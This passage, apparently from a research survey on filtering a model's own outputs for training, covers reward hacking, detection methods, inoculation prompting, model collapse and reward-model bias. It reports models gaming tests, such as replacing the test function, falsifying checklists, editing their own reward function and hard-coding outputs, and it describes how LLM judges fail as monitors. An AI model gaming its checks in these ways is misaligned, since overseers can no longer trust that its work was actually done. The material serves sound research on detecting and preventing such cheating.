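The filter would have the same weakness with self-generated data, since a test that accepts a teacher's cheats also accepts the model's own. However, the model may cheat much less often at first. In *Steering RL Training*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) gave Qwen3-4B programming problems with a loophole that let it replace the function that ran the tests. Before training, it cheated or tried to in only 0.09% of its answers. At that rate, cheats would still make up nearly 2% of accepted answers on prompts that the model solves 5% of the time. This is a greater concern for a developer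 who follows filtered fine-tuning with reinforcement learning than for one who stops after a single round.

Some direct evidence comes from self-generated data. In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) used expert iteration to train GPT-4o-mini on a series of tasks that it could pass only by gaming them, such as by editing a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. This means p = 0, and every accepted answer is a cheat. They fine-tuned the model on its accepted attempts at each task before moving to the next. A final test, which they never used for training, gave the model a chance to edit its own reward function.

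When the model had one attempt at each problem, it never edited the function, and the researchers stopped two of three runs early because too few attempts passed. When it could see its reward, reflect and retry up to four times, it occasionally edited the function in two of three runs. Before any fine-tuning, the same kind of reflection led GPT-4o-mini to falsify a checklist in 2% of its sequences of attempts, compared with none of 10,000 single attempts. A search that finds more good answers can therefore also find more cheats. The experiment was small, and cheats would be a minority in ordinary data.

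### Cheating learned from honest answers

Removing every cheating answer from the training data may not stop a model from learning to cheat. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) reports that cheating increased even though all the training answers were honest. GPT-4o-mini wrote programs for problems whose prompts included several tests, one of them wrong. A program could pass the wrong test only by treating it as a special case, which the researchers counted as cheating. With a system prompt telling it to pass the tests even if this meant writing special cases, the model cheated 28% of the time.

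The researchers then drew ten answers per problem and used a language-model judge and manual checks to select honest ones and discard any remaining cheating answers. This left only 146 examples. They fine-tuned the model on these without the prompt that encouraged cheating and tested it on new problems of the same kind.

GPT-4o-mini cheated more after this training than before it, and so did GPT-4o when trained on the same examples. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated often to begin with, cheated less. But all four cheated more than when the researchers trained them on the same answers with the encouraging prompt left in.

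The researchers blame the reasoning before the answers. In one example, the model had to write a function that returns the smallest of three numbers, but a test wrongly expected 20 from 10, 20 and 0. The model noticed the error, considered adding a condition to pass the test anyway, and then wrote the correct function. The filter accepted the honest program, so fine-tuning also trained the model on the reasoning about how to pass a wrong test.

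In the online discussion of the experiment, a critic asked for a random sample of the reasoning because the published examples all looked suspicious. A researcher then drew ten traces, of which two were suspicious, one was borderline and seven looked innocent. A fuller analysis found that 50% of the traces mentioned the tests, 32% contained a stated intention to pass them and 20% identified a test as wrong. Another critic suggested that the filter had removed the problems that invited cheating, leaving those where the reasoning mentioned cheating but the answer didn't cheat. The researchers replied that drawing ten answers per problem usually let them keep an honest one, even on problems where cheating was common.

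Critics also asked for a model trained on the programs alone, to show whether the reasoning was responsible, and the researchers agreed that this would be valuable. The effect also appeared in other models, which is evidence against the explanation that the data carried a hidden signal only GPT-4o-mini could pick up. But the effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, so such a signal may have contributed.

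The researchers doubt that this mechanism explains cheating by today's leading models. It still matters whenever a developer generates answers under one prompt and trains under another, as *STaR* does when it removes the hint that revealed the answer. A follow-up, *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, reduced gaming by reversing the contrast, using a prompt that discouraged misbehaviour during sampling and a more permissive one during training.

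A perfect filter can also fail because it defines cheating too narrowly, as experiments with the test-replacing loophole showed. Qwen3-4B cheated 79% of the time after reinforcement learning without protection. When Wong and colleagues excluded every cheat from the updates, the rate fell to 0.9%. But in a later study with more runs, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), cheating became common in four of ten runs despite the same perfect filter. The filter excluded an answer only if it both replaced the tests and failed to solve the problem. Correct answers that replaced the tests stayed in the data, so the model kept learning to tamper. Rejecting every answer that replaces the tests, even if it solves the problem, should close this gap.

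Filters for other kinds of misbehaviour could fail in the same way. Training data that pass a safety screen might still make a model misaligned if they show habits that the screen doesn't check for.

### Gradient fingerprints

Some cheats leave little trace in the text. If a prompt accidentally reveals the answer, a model can copy it and write a plausible derivation. On multiple-choice questions, it can guess. A model that solves 5% of five-option questions and guesses at random on the rest gets 24% right, and about four fifths of its accepted answers are lucky guesses.

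Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, look for such cheats in the model's computations. Their method, GRIFT, computes the gradient of the fine-tuning loss for each answer, which gives the direction in which training on that answer would change the model's parameters. To save computation, it does this only for small sets of added parameters in five layers, then compresses the result into a short vector. A clustering algorithm divides the vectors into two groups. An expert (a language model in the experiments) inspects 16 examples from each group to decide which group contains the cheats. GRIFT then scores every answer by its relative distance from the centres of the two groups.

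To test the filter, the researchers used reinforcement learning on tasks with loopholes and stopped before cheating became dominant. They sampled new answers from the partly trained model, kept those with correct results, filtered them, and fine-tuned on what remained. The mathematics and programming prompts contained disguised hints, and the logic questions were multiple choice. The table gives accuracy in percent. For mathematics and programming, an answer counted as correct only if the model also solved the problem when the hint was wrong.

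| Training | Mathematics | Programming | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without the loophole | 48.4 | 36.5 | – |
| Reinforcement learning with the loophole, to the end | 5.7 | 16.2 | 44.3 |
| Starting point for fine-tuning | 30.5 | 19.6 | 45.6 |
| Fine-tuning on random correct answers | 32.0 | 15.9 | 48.3 |
| Fine-tuning on answers selected by TRACE | 35.0 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
| Fine-tuning on answers selected by GRIFT | 37.1 | 23.3 | 53.5 |

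Random selection is equivalent to an ordinary correctness filter. In programming, it lowered the model's score by 3.7 points, and TRACE, a rival method for detecting cheats, lowered it slightly more. Training on a poorly filtered set can therefore make a model worse, although even random selection helped a little in mathematics and logic.

GRIFT did best on all three tasks but did not fully repair the damage. Of the mathematics answers it selected, 88% were honest, compared with 71% for TRACE. In logic, it beat TRACE by only seven questions out of 230. Detection also worsened once over 90% of the answers were cheats, because the clustering algorithm tends to produce groups of similar size. The same tendency could cause problems when cheats are very rare, as in the Countdown-Code data, but Wang and colleagues concentrated on the period after cheating had appeared and before it became dominant.

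### Stronger tests and process checks

The most direct remedy is to lower h by improving the test. If a second check catches 90% of cheats and rejects no honest answers, contamination at a 5% success rate falls from 9.1% to 1.0%. In Countdown-Code, comparing the returned files with the originals catches every cheat, and denying the model access to the test file would prevent this kind of tampering. Removing the cheats before fine-tuning gave a true reward of about 0.78, the highest of the remedies Khalifa and colleagues tried. The check is worth some effort because the developer runs it only once on a fixed dataset.

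Penalising cheats during reinforcement learning also held cheating below 20% while true reward continued to improve. Telling the model not to tamper with the test worked badly. The stricter version of the instruction stopped the cheating but reduced true reward to zero.

Where no reliable test exists, developers can check how the model reached its answer. They can have a language model read the reasoning for signs of cheating. Another method, TRACE, cuts the reasoning short at several points and measures how early the model can produce an accepted answer. An early one suggests cheating, since copying a hint takes little reasoning. Wang and colleagues compared these two methods and a third, GRIFT, using F1, which is high only if a method finds most cheats and raises few false alarms. On programming tasks, GRIFT scored around 80%, TRACE 60% and a language model reading the reasoning 10%.

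GRIFT requires access to the model's parameters and a person or capable model to label the groups. A language-model judge is easier to use but can get worse as training proceeds. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, a judge that classified 67% of answers correctly before training was right only about half the time during training. Excluding the answers it flagged did not stop cheating in two of three runs. In one run the answers became unusually long, and the judge was less accurate on long answers. The perfect-labels experiment suggests that process checks could also be used to remove honest answers whose reasoning dwells on cheating, but the researchers did not test this.

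### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting leaves the cheats in the data and changes the prompts. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, train with an added instruction in each prompt to produce the unwanted behaviour, such as code that passes only the provided test. They remove the instruction when the model is in use. The idea is that the model learns to cheat when asked and is less likely to learn cheating as a general habit. This reverses the perfect-labels experiment, which removed a request to cheat before training. Tan and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, argue similarly that if an instruction already makes the behaviour likely, the model has to change less to fit the data.

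Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on programs that all cheated by hard-coding the expected output. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the trained model wrote more correct programs than the original, presumably because it still learned correct syntax and how to follow instructions. When half the programs were honest, all four prompts led to this improvement. Unrelated instructions worked much worse, so the prompt's content matters.

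The main advantage of inoculation prompting is that the trainer only has to guess what kind of cheating might be present, not identify individual cases. A wrong guess may do little harm, since using inoculation prompts on clean data didn't significantly reduce ability on the tasks, although in one setting it weakened instruction-following. But wording can matter a great deal. In a test on sycophancy, replacing "Behave" with "Respond" in "Behave as if the above solution is correct" made the prompt much less effective. Prompts that most strongly produced the unwanted behaviour before training usually worked best.

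Results in reinforcement learning are less consistent. On Countdown-Code, inoculated models cheated almost every time during training but hardly ever after the instruction was removed. Their true reward fell early in training and only partly recovered. In Wong and colleagues' environment, some inoculated runs ended with little cheating and others with almost constant cheating.

A more limited aim is to stop cheating from spreading into other kinds of misconduct. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on programming problems with wrong tests until it cheated nearly every time. The model also became more likely to misbehave in unrelated scenarios, for example by framing a colleague. With inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt described cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated but scored about as well on these scenarios as models that had never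 learned to cheat. Teaching it the same view beforehand, through about 56,000 synthetic documents, made the later misconduct worse. They note that a separate replication on other models found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting.

*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tests a version of inoculation that reduces how often the unwanted behaviour appears unprompted, but finds that the model still produces it when a user explicitly asks. Mixing in clean examples under the same instruction substantially weakened this response but did not eliminate it.

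## What is lost when the loop is repeated?

Small losses can accumulate over repeated rounds. The answers to a prompt can become more alike, and hard prompts can disappear from the training data because the model rarely solves them. The reward can also stop tracking quality if it depends on the model's own outputs. These losses have different causes, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

### How selection narrows the answers

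*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses a loop in which people choose among a model's outputs. The motivating example is image services such as Midjourney, which show several images for each prompt and let users pick one to enlarge. These picks end up in public datasets that can be used to train later models. In the analysis, the model draws K candidates and a user picks one with probability proportional to exp(r), where r is the candidate's reward. This selection rule is soft best-of-n with β = 1, and the next model copies the distribution of the picks.

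When K is very large, one round changes the probability of an answer y to

new p(y) = old p(y) × exp(r(y)) / (average of exp(r) over the old model's answers)

The denominator is the same for every answer, so each round multiplies the odds between two answers by the exponential of their reward difference. After t rounds, the result is the exponential tilt of the base model with β = 1/t. Repeating the loop therefore has the same effect as steadily lowering the penalty for moving away from the base model.

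Suppose a model generates two correct solutions to a problem, A 10% of the time and B 90% of the time, and the reward model scores A 0.5 higher because of its style. With many candidates, each round multiplies the odds in favour of A by exp(0.5), or about 1.65. The table shows A's share of the answers.

| Rounds | Very many candidates | Two candidates | Very many candidates, with half the training data from the original model |
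|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 58% | 26% | 18% |
| 10 | 94% | 53% | 19% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 94% | 19% |

A mild preference for a style is enough to nearly eliminate a correct solution over repeated rounds. This happens more slowly with two candidates than with more, because a round that samples K candidates can make an answer at most K times as likely.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of exp(r) rises in each round by at least

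(K − 1)/K × variance of exp(r) / exp(r_max)

where r_max is the highest reward the original model's answers can reach. The guaranteed gain depends on differences in reward between answers, and repeated selection removes those differences. In the long run, the average approaches its maximum, the variance falls to zero, and the model writes only the answers with the highest reward. Answers that tie for the highest reward keep their original proportions. A perfect right-or-wrong verifier should therefore cause less narrowing than a reward model, since it does not favour one correct solution over another. The proof assumes that each new model copies the selected distribution exactly.

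The researchers tested the theory on an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, the generator made 50,000 images and the filter kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's estimate that the image showed an airplane, the generator came to make almost only airplanes. In another test, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it chose. This reward didn't target any class, but the number of images in each class still became increasingly unequal because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. A filter can therefore change the balance between groups without measuring group membership.

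### Model collapse without selection

A model trained repeatedly on its own outputs can also lose variety without any filter. A model that copied its own distribution exactly would not change, but each round uses a finite sample. An answer with a probability of one in 1,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing in 1,000 samples. If it doesn't appear, a model that copied the sample exactly would never write it again. Imperfect training adds errors, and researchers call the accumulated damage model collapse.

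*No Model Required* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which outputs became less varied with each generation, in proportion to the share of synthetic data. Sentence structure lost variety faster than vocabulary or meaning. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes that damage can appear after only a few rounds and that performance on rare subjects suffers early.

Unlimited samples and perfect training would prevent this kind of collapse, but not the narrowing that selection causes. Both can occur in real loops. In *Break Step* (2026), language models with 1 to 4 billion parameters continued 4,200 prompts per generation, and a quality filter kept 2,100 of the continuations. The models' vocabulary became less varied at very different speeds, fastest in several StableLM, Minitron and Granite models and slowest in SmolLM2-1.7B. *Break Step* fine-tuned a fresh copy of the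 base model each time, so restarting from the original parameters does not prevent the loss if the training text comes from the previous generation. It also reused the same random seed, so the speeds may differ in ordinary training.

Spreading the data across several models can slow the decline. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) divided a fixed amount of data among groups of models that then trained on their collective output. Groups of one or two predicted text well at first but soon became much worse. Over ten rounds, groups of four predicted text best on average, while a group of 16 started badly and improved.

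### What reference data prevent

Trainers can limit the drift by mixing human-made data or the original model's outputs into every round. Gulcehre and colleagues did this by keeping high-scoring human translations in their training set. In the two-answer example, using the original model's answers for half the data keeps A's share at about 19%. If training copies this mixture exactly, no answer can fall below half its original probability.

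Ferbach and colleagues also prove a limit on the total drift. If there are λ selected examples for every reference example, and λ is less than 1/(K − 1), the KL divergence from the reference distribution never exceeds

−log(1 − λ(K − 1))

With two candidates and twice as much reference data as selected data, the limit is 0.69 nats. With four candidates, the guarantee holds only if selected examples make up less than a quarter of the training set. The average of exp(r) still stays above its starting value unless all the rewards are equal. In the CIFAR-10 test with the confidence reward, using twice as many real images as selected ones kept the classes roughly equal, while the average reward rose and then levelled off.

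The researchers prove that, in a loop without selection, real reference data can bring the model back to its best fit to those data if it starts near that fit and can represent the data closely enough. With selection, the model doesn't return to that fit, because each round again favours high rewards.

Reference data also protect against errors in the reward. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) extends the theory to users with differing preferences. Without reference data, the average reward rises when the reward has no errors, but small errors make the loop unstable. Adding reference data keeps it stable despite these errors. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) studies several models that train on each other's outputs. In this setting, even well-meant selection can work against users' preferences.

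### Preferences that change with exposure

The analysis so far assumes that users' preferences stay fixed. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, let users come to prefer what the model shows them. Each output has a set of features, and its reward measures how well these features match the users' current preferences. After each round, those preferences move a small step towards the average features of the new model's outputs.

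Without reference data, this loop has many possible end points. Any single output can end up as the only one the model produces and the one users prefer. An output with a large enough early advantage takes over, so the result depends on where the loop starts. In one CIFAR-10 run, users initially preferred airplanes, and the airplane share rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When users initially preferred cats, cats took over instead.

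With enough reference data, the theory predicts that the loop reaches the same end point from any start. When 90% of each training set consisted of ordinary CIFAR-10 images, all ten classes stayed about equally common whether users initially preferred airplanes or cats. However, this experiment is far outside the theorem's conditions, which at the selection strength Wei and colleagues used would require selected images to make up less than one ten-billionth of the data. The researchers acknowledge that this condition is a worst case, so the practical threshold still has to be found by experiment.

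The mix of classes in the reference data matters as well as the amount. The researchers wanted each of four classes to make up more than 8% of the output, and assigned a higher collection cost to examples of those classes. When the reference set had equal numbers of every class, all four were still below 8% with reference images as half the data. Raising the share to 80% met the target at a cost of 65,600 units. A reference set weighted to suit the target met it with 33% reference images, at a cost of 44,043 units.

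### Selections that work against users

Some selections may be malicious. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, consider a company that pays people to choose bad outputs on a rival's platform. They prove that genuine users' average reward still rises if the malicious preferences correlate positively with the genuine ones. The guarantee fails if the correlation is negative.

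The strength of the malicious preferences also matters. In the two-answer example with many candidates and no reference data, if a fifth of the picks come from people who favour B by 0.5, A still takes over, but more slowly. If those people favour B by 2, A's share settles at about 62%.

Adding real data limits how far the model moves but does not correct the direction of the selection, so it is not a sufficient defence. Wei and Zhang also designed attacks that flip a limited number of preference labels, and showed experimentally that these attacks can push a model away from what users want.

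Their condition is also relevant to overoptimization because the correlation depends on the current model's outputs. These outputs change every round, so a faulty reward can meet the condition in the first round and fail it in a later one.

### How hard prompts disappear

Repeating the loop can increase a correctness filter's bias towards easy prompts. In the earlier example with success rates of 90%, 20% and 2%, the hardest group supplies 1.8% of the accepted answers. If training raises the first two rates to 99% and 60% but leaves the hardest group at 2%, that group's share falls to 1.2%.

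*Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling* (Ding, Xi and colleagues, 2024) calls this loss tail narrowing. The researchers first trained four models on human solutions to mathematics problems. In later rounds, each model wrote solutions, and the researchers retrained its original pretrained version on the correct ones. Compared with the human data, the self-written MATH solutions came from easier problems, were shorter and used more predictable wording.

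On GSM8K, most of the gain came in the first round, and progress stopped after the third. With only one or two samples per problem, three of the four models became worse than after training on human solutions. Adding a human solution for every problem the model had failed improved the results at every sample size. This suggests that the missing hard problems were part of the cause, although the extra human data could also have helped in other ways.

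Their remedy gives the model extra attempts, with guidance, at problems it solves less than half the time. The guidance is one of four kinds: the known answer, a complete human solution, comments from a stronger model on a failed attempt, or the opening steps of a human solution, which is called state reset. The table shows results for Llama3-8B. Coverage here is the share of training problems solved at least once, and accuracy is the average on three tests related to the training data.

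| Training data | Samples drawn | Coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions only | – | – | 37.3% |
| Own solutions, 8 samples per problem | 240,000 | 68.6% | 36.9% |
| Up to 128 unguided samples on hard problems | 1,260,000 | 88.7% | 37.6% |
| Guidance from the known answer | 310,000 | 98.5% | 38.7% |
| Guidance from a complete solution | 290,000 | 99.8% | 39.1% |
| Guidance from a stronger model | 310,000 | 97.3% | 39.3% |
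| Guidance from opening steps | 320,000 | 90.2% | 41.6% |

Guidance worked better than drawing about four times as many samples, but higher coverage did not always bring higher accuracy. Giving the model the opening steps of a solution led to the lowest coverage of the four kinds of guidance but the best accuracy, perhaps because the model still had to finish the solution itself. When it saw complete solutions, it tended to skip steps. All four methods use human solutions, known answers or a stronger model, so their gains don't show that a model can restore the hard problems without such help.

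Coverage can fall quickly with difficulty, even in one round. In *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models rank lists of videos for individual users. They drew eight answers per prompt and kept at most one, which had to give first place to the video the user had engaged with. The smaller model, with 1.7 billion parameters, produced an acceptable answer for 62% of ten-item lists, 41% of twenty-item lists and 13% of hundred-item lists. Hundred-item lists made up 15% of the prompts but only 6% of the training set.

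Many of the rankings may also have been accepted by luck. Eight independent random rankings would put the right video first at least once on 57% of ten-item lists, not far below the model's 62%. This could partly explain why the filtered data did not improve results. On a ranking score from 0 to 1, the smaller model went from 0.225 to 0.223, and an 8-billion-parameter model fell from 0.237 to 0.211.

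### When agreement becomes the reward

Unlike a fixed verifier, a reward based on the model's own answers changes from round to round as the model changes. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tested such a reward on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and every solution whose final answer matched the most common one earned a reward of 1. The researchers used reinforcement learning, but a filter that keeps majority answers creates the same incentive.

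Accuracy on three competition tests peaked at about twice the base model's level. When the training problems came from MATH or past AIME competitions, the peak roughly matched that of training with known answers. When the model trained on DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as the reward and the KL divergence from the base model jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost any problem, a strategy that earns the maximum reward.

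Voting is part of the explanation because, as in sharpening, it strengthens whichever answer is already ahead. Suppose a problem has two plausible answers, and in each round the trainer draws three solutions per problem, keeps one from the majority and trains a model that exactly reproduces the distribution of kept answers. If the model starts by giving the right answer 60% of the time, this rises to 65%, 72%, 80%, 90% and 97% over five rounds. If the model starts at 40%, its accuracy falls to 3% over the same period. *Co-RL* (2026) proves that a probability of one half is an unstable balance point for majority-vote reinforcement learning with two answers. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves more generally that the probability of the most likely answer approaches 1.

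Drawing more samples does not solve this problem, because it identifies the model's most common answer more reliably without making that answer more accurate. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) found that drawing 16 or more samples per prompt made models converge and collapse sooner.

The model can end up giving the same answer to different problems, which voting on each problem separately doesn't explain. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes this collapse to parameters that affect all answers in the same way, for example by favouring a particular number. Rewards on every problem reinforce such a parameter, whereas a parameter that affects a single problem is reinforced only by rewards on that problem. Removing the shared effect prevented collapse, and adding it back caused collapse. Collapse also increased with the size of the training set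 and the base model's entropy.

This may also explain why the method works at first. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines whether the errors across a batch of problems have a shared component. Wrong votes can largely cancel out if they push the model in unrelated directions, but they become dangerous when they push it in the same direction.

Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to avoid the collapse:

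- Stop training when accuracy peaks on a small set of problems with known answers. Holding out 1% of DAPO was enough, because accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test.
- Take the majority answers from the original model and keep them fixed. This made training more stable and gave similar accuracy, so updating the votes brought little benefit.
- Train only on the easiest third of the problems. Even without known answers, the researchers could select these by how strongly the model's answers agreed. The model did not collapse over three passes through the data, and it performed about as well as one trained on all of DAPO with known answers.

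The last remedy conflicts with the remedy for tail narrowing, which is to add more hard problems. A rare accepted answer to a hard problem is usually worth keeping when the verifier is reliable, but answers accepted by majority vote are often wrong on hard problems. Adding more of these problems can then speed up the collapse.

*Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows that a reward model trained on human judgements can also pick up biases from the model it is supposed to correct when the preference data is drawn from that model's own outputs.

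## What does a reward filter do to different groups of people?

A reward filter changes the balance between groups whenever it accepts their examples at different rates. A group can be people who write the prompts, people the prompts describe, or people whose dialect or viewpoint appears in the answers. The filter can do this without any information about group membership, as in the earlier image experiment.

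### How group shares change

Of N sampled answers, a group with share s supplies sN. If the filter accepts a fraction g of that group's answers and a fraction a of all answers, then sgN of the group's answers pass, out of aN in total. Therefore

new share = s × g / a

Suppose a group supplies 10% of the samples, and the filter accepts 20% of them, compared with 40% of everyone else's. Of 1,000 samples, 20 from the group and 360 from the others pass, so the group's share falls from 10% to 5.3%. Acceptance rates of 2% and 4% would produce the same drop, because only their ratio matters.

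A stricter filter usually makes the ratio more unequal. The table shows what happens if scores follow a bell curve and the group's average is a quarter of a standard deviation lower.

| Acceptance rate for others | Acceptance rate for the group | Group's share, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 8.2% |
| 10% | 6.3% | 6.5% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 5.3% |

A trainer who reuses the same prompts starts every round with the original shares of any groups defined by their prompts. But when a group is defined by a feature of the answers, its losses can accumulate, because the next model writes fewer such answers. If the filter always keeps other answers at twice the rate and each new model perfectly reproduces the mix of kept answers, a 10% share would fall to 5.3%, 2.7% and then 1.4% over three rounds. With a fixed threshold, the decline would stop after one round of perfect copying, but it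 can continue with best-of-n or a rising threshold.

### Best-of-n keeps every prompt but not every kind of answer

Best-of-n selects one of the n answers sampled for each prompt, so each group of prompts keeps its share of the data. If the reward model scores all answers to one group's prompts too low by the same amount, this doesn't change which answers it picks.

A viewpoint or dialect can disappear when the filter chooses among answers to a single prompt. Suppose a model's answers to a political question are split evenly between two sides, the reward model always scores one side slightly higher, and the filter keeps the highest-scoring of n answers. An answer on the other side is kept only if all n answers take that side, which has probability 1/2ⁿ, or about 6% for n = 4 and 0.4% for n = 8. In practice the scores of the two sides overlap, so the disfavoured side declines more slowly.

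*From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) shows that this kind of selection can change a model's politics. The reward was a weighted sum of scores on 89 criteria derived from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models. The researchers varied the weights on liberal and conservative argument but kept the same 1,000 political questions and candidate answers in every run. They fine-tuned three models on the highest-scoring answer to each question. All three moved towards the side the reward favoured, including on topics excluded from training, such as abortion and guns. The researchers changed the reward deliberately and used special instructions to make the candidates differ, so the experiment doesn't show how far an ordinary reward model would shift a model's politics.

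### Reward models score groups differently

In *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, Song, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested eight reward models on scientific abstracts. They treated eight fields, such as physics and economics, as occupational groups and collected 2,000 papers from each. Each prompt gave a paper's title and asked for an abstract, and the answer was the paper's own abstract. Since experts wrote all the abstracts, the researchers expected a fair reward model to give every field the same average score.

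None of the eight reward models gave every field the same average score. The F statistic, which compares variation between groups with variation inside them, is about 1 when groups do not differ, but here it ranged from 70 to 518. For every reward model, at least 23 of the 28 pairs of fields differed significantly.

With 16,000 abstracts, even small differences between fields are statistically significant, so their size is more informative. The F statistics imply that field accounted for about 3% of the variance in scores under the model where it mattered least and 18% under the model where it mattered most. Suppose a trainer kept the top tenth of all the abstracts, and scores followed a bell curve within each field. Under the first model, the trainer would keep about 7% of the abstracts from a field whose average was a typical distance below the overall average, and 13% from a field the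 same distance above it. Under the second model, the rates would be 3% and 17%. Ranking the answers to each prompt separately would avoid this problem.

The benchmark is only indirect evidence about race or gender, because academic fields are not protected groups and their abstracts may differ in length or style. Its evidence that better reward models are fairer is also weak. The fairness measure divides the largest difference between groups by the model's average score, but the zero point of a reward scale is arbitrary. The top-ranked reward model looked fair by this measure but had the second-highest F statistic.

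### Dialect

The evidence is more direct for African American Language (AAL), a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) took 1,843 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and used rules checked by AAL speakers to rewrite them in AAL. All 17 reward models tested picked the preferred answer less often in the AAL versions. The drop averaged 4 percentage points and was statistically significant for 12 models. OffsetBias lost 5 points even though it had been retrained against style biases.

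Best-of-n would keep all the prompts in African American Language (AAL) but would more often select a worse answer for them. In one example, where a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, the reward model preferred a refusal when the exchange was in mainstream English but an answer that gave the PIN when it was in AAL.

All 17 reward models also gave higher scores on average to replies in mainstream English than to replies in AAL, even when the prompt was in AAL. The effect sizes ranged from 0.34 to 0.85. If these are measured in standard deviations of the score differences, and the differences follow a bell curve, the mainstream reply would score higher in 63% to 80% of direct comparisons.

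Awkward rewriting may explain some of this preference, since AAL speakers rated one set of the rewriting rules only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. On texts written by people, six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored AAL higher and two showed no significant difference. Those texts were mostly social media posts without prompts, so they poorly match a reward model's usual input. It is also unclear which dialect a reply should use. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less desirable than one that used standard English.

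The studies of abstracts and dialect measured scores, but neither filtered a training set, so the unequal acceptance rates and worse selected answers are inferences from those scores.

### Who labels the preferences

Reward models may pick up some of these differences from the people who label their training data. In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) showed 1,000 online workers pairs of similar, often toxic comments that mentioned different groups. The workers judged whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete one comment and keep the other.

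Age, education and political affiliation affected people's own judgements. The odds of accepting unequal treatment were 0.85 times as high for workers aged 38 or over as for younger workers, and 0.79 times as high for those with only a high school education as for those with a bachelor's degree. At the second ratio, if 30% of the graduates accepted unequal treatment, 25% of the high school group would. Gender had no detectable effect, and race affected only what workers thought the average American would say. These differences may be larger than usual because the researchers chose comments on which earlier annotators had disagreed.

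Classifiers trained on different groups' judgements also behaved differently, but a classifier trained on one group usually predicted that group's judgements no better than the other classifiers did. Recruiting annotators from a group therefore doesn't guarantee that a reward model will represent that group's views.

### From biased labels to a biased model

Gaebler and colleagues also traced a gender bias from the preference labels, through a reward model's selections, into a fine-tuned model. Each prompt described a person and asked which of two occupations to recommend. Women held at least 90% of the positions in one and at most 10% in the other. The researchers varied only the person's name and pronouns. A model unaffected by gender would follow the stereotype half the time.

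The researchers took a language model's preferences between the two recommendations and flipped each one that went against the stereotype with a probability between 0 and 1. They then trained five reward models on 400 of the resulting pairs. Each reward model selected one of two answers to each of 2,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned a language model on the selected answers.

The more bias the researchers added to the labels, the more often the fine-tuned models followed the stereotype on new job prompts. The bias also carried over to film recommendations, which were not in the training data. A reward built from separately scored criteria passed on much less of the bias.

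This is direct evidence that reward-filtered fine-tuning can transmit a demographic bias. However, the researchers added the bias themselves, requested one candidate answer for each job instead of sampling freely, and trained once per setting. The experiment doesn't measure how much bias ordinary preference data would transmit.

Some reward models acquire demographic biases from ordinary data. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) reports that reward models trained on public preference datasets showed racial and gender bias when the researchers added short demographic statements. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, found that a recent reward model gave the same answer a higher score when the prompt named a white or male person instead of a black or female one. The difference was larger for answers that a model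 had originally written for the white or male version of the prompt.

Best-of-n compares only answers to the same prompt, so a constant bonus for one group's prompts would not affect which answer it picks, but a preference for different kinds of answers depending on the group would. Demir and colleagues used this reward model to test GRPO, which also compares only answers to the same prompt. They used pairs of prompts that differed only in race or gender, where the difference should not have affected the answer. Training made the model more helpful but also widened the differences in how it treated the groups, in yes-or-no decisions and in the content and tone of longer answers. The starting model was unusually even-handed because the researchers had fine-tuned it on conversations that never mentioned people, so training a typical model might widen the differences less.

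Reinforcement learning can also reduce bias. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models before and after this stage. Harmful gender stereotypes became less common in all 19 tasks that the researchers selected for this comparison. The effect probably depends on what the reward favours, and a filter's effect should too.

### Five rounds without a filter

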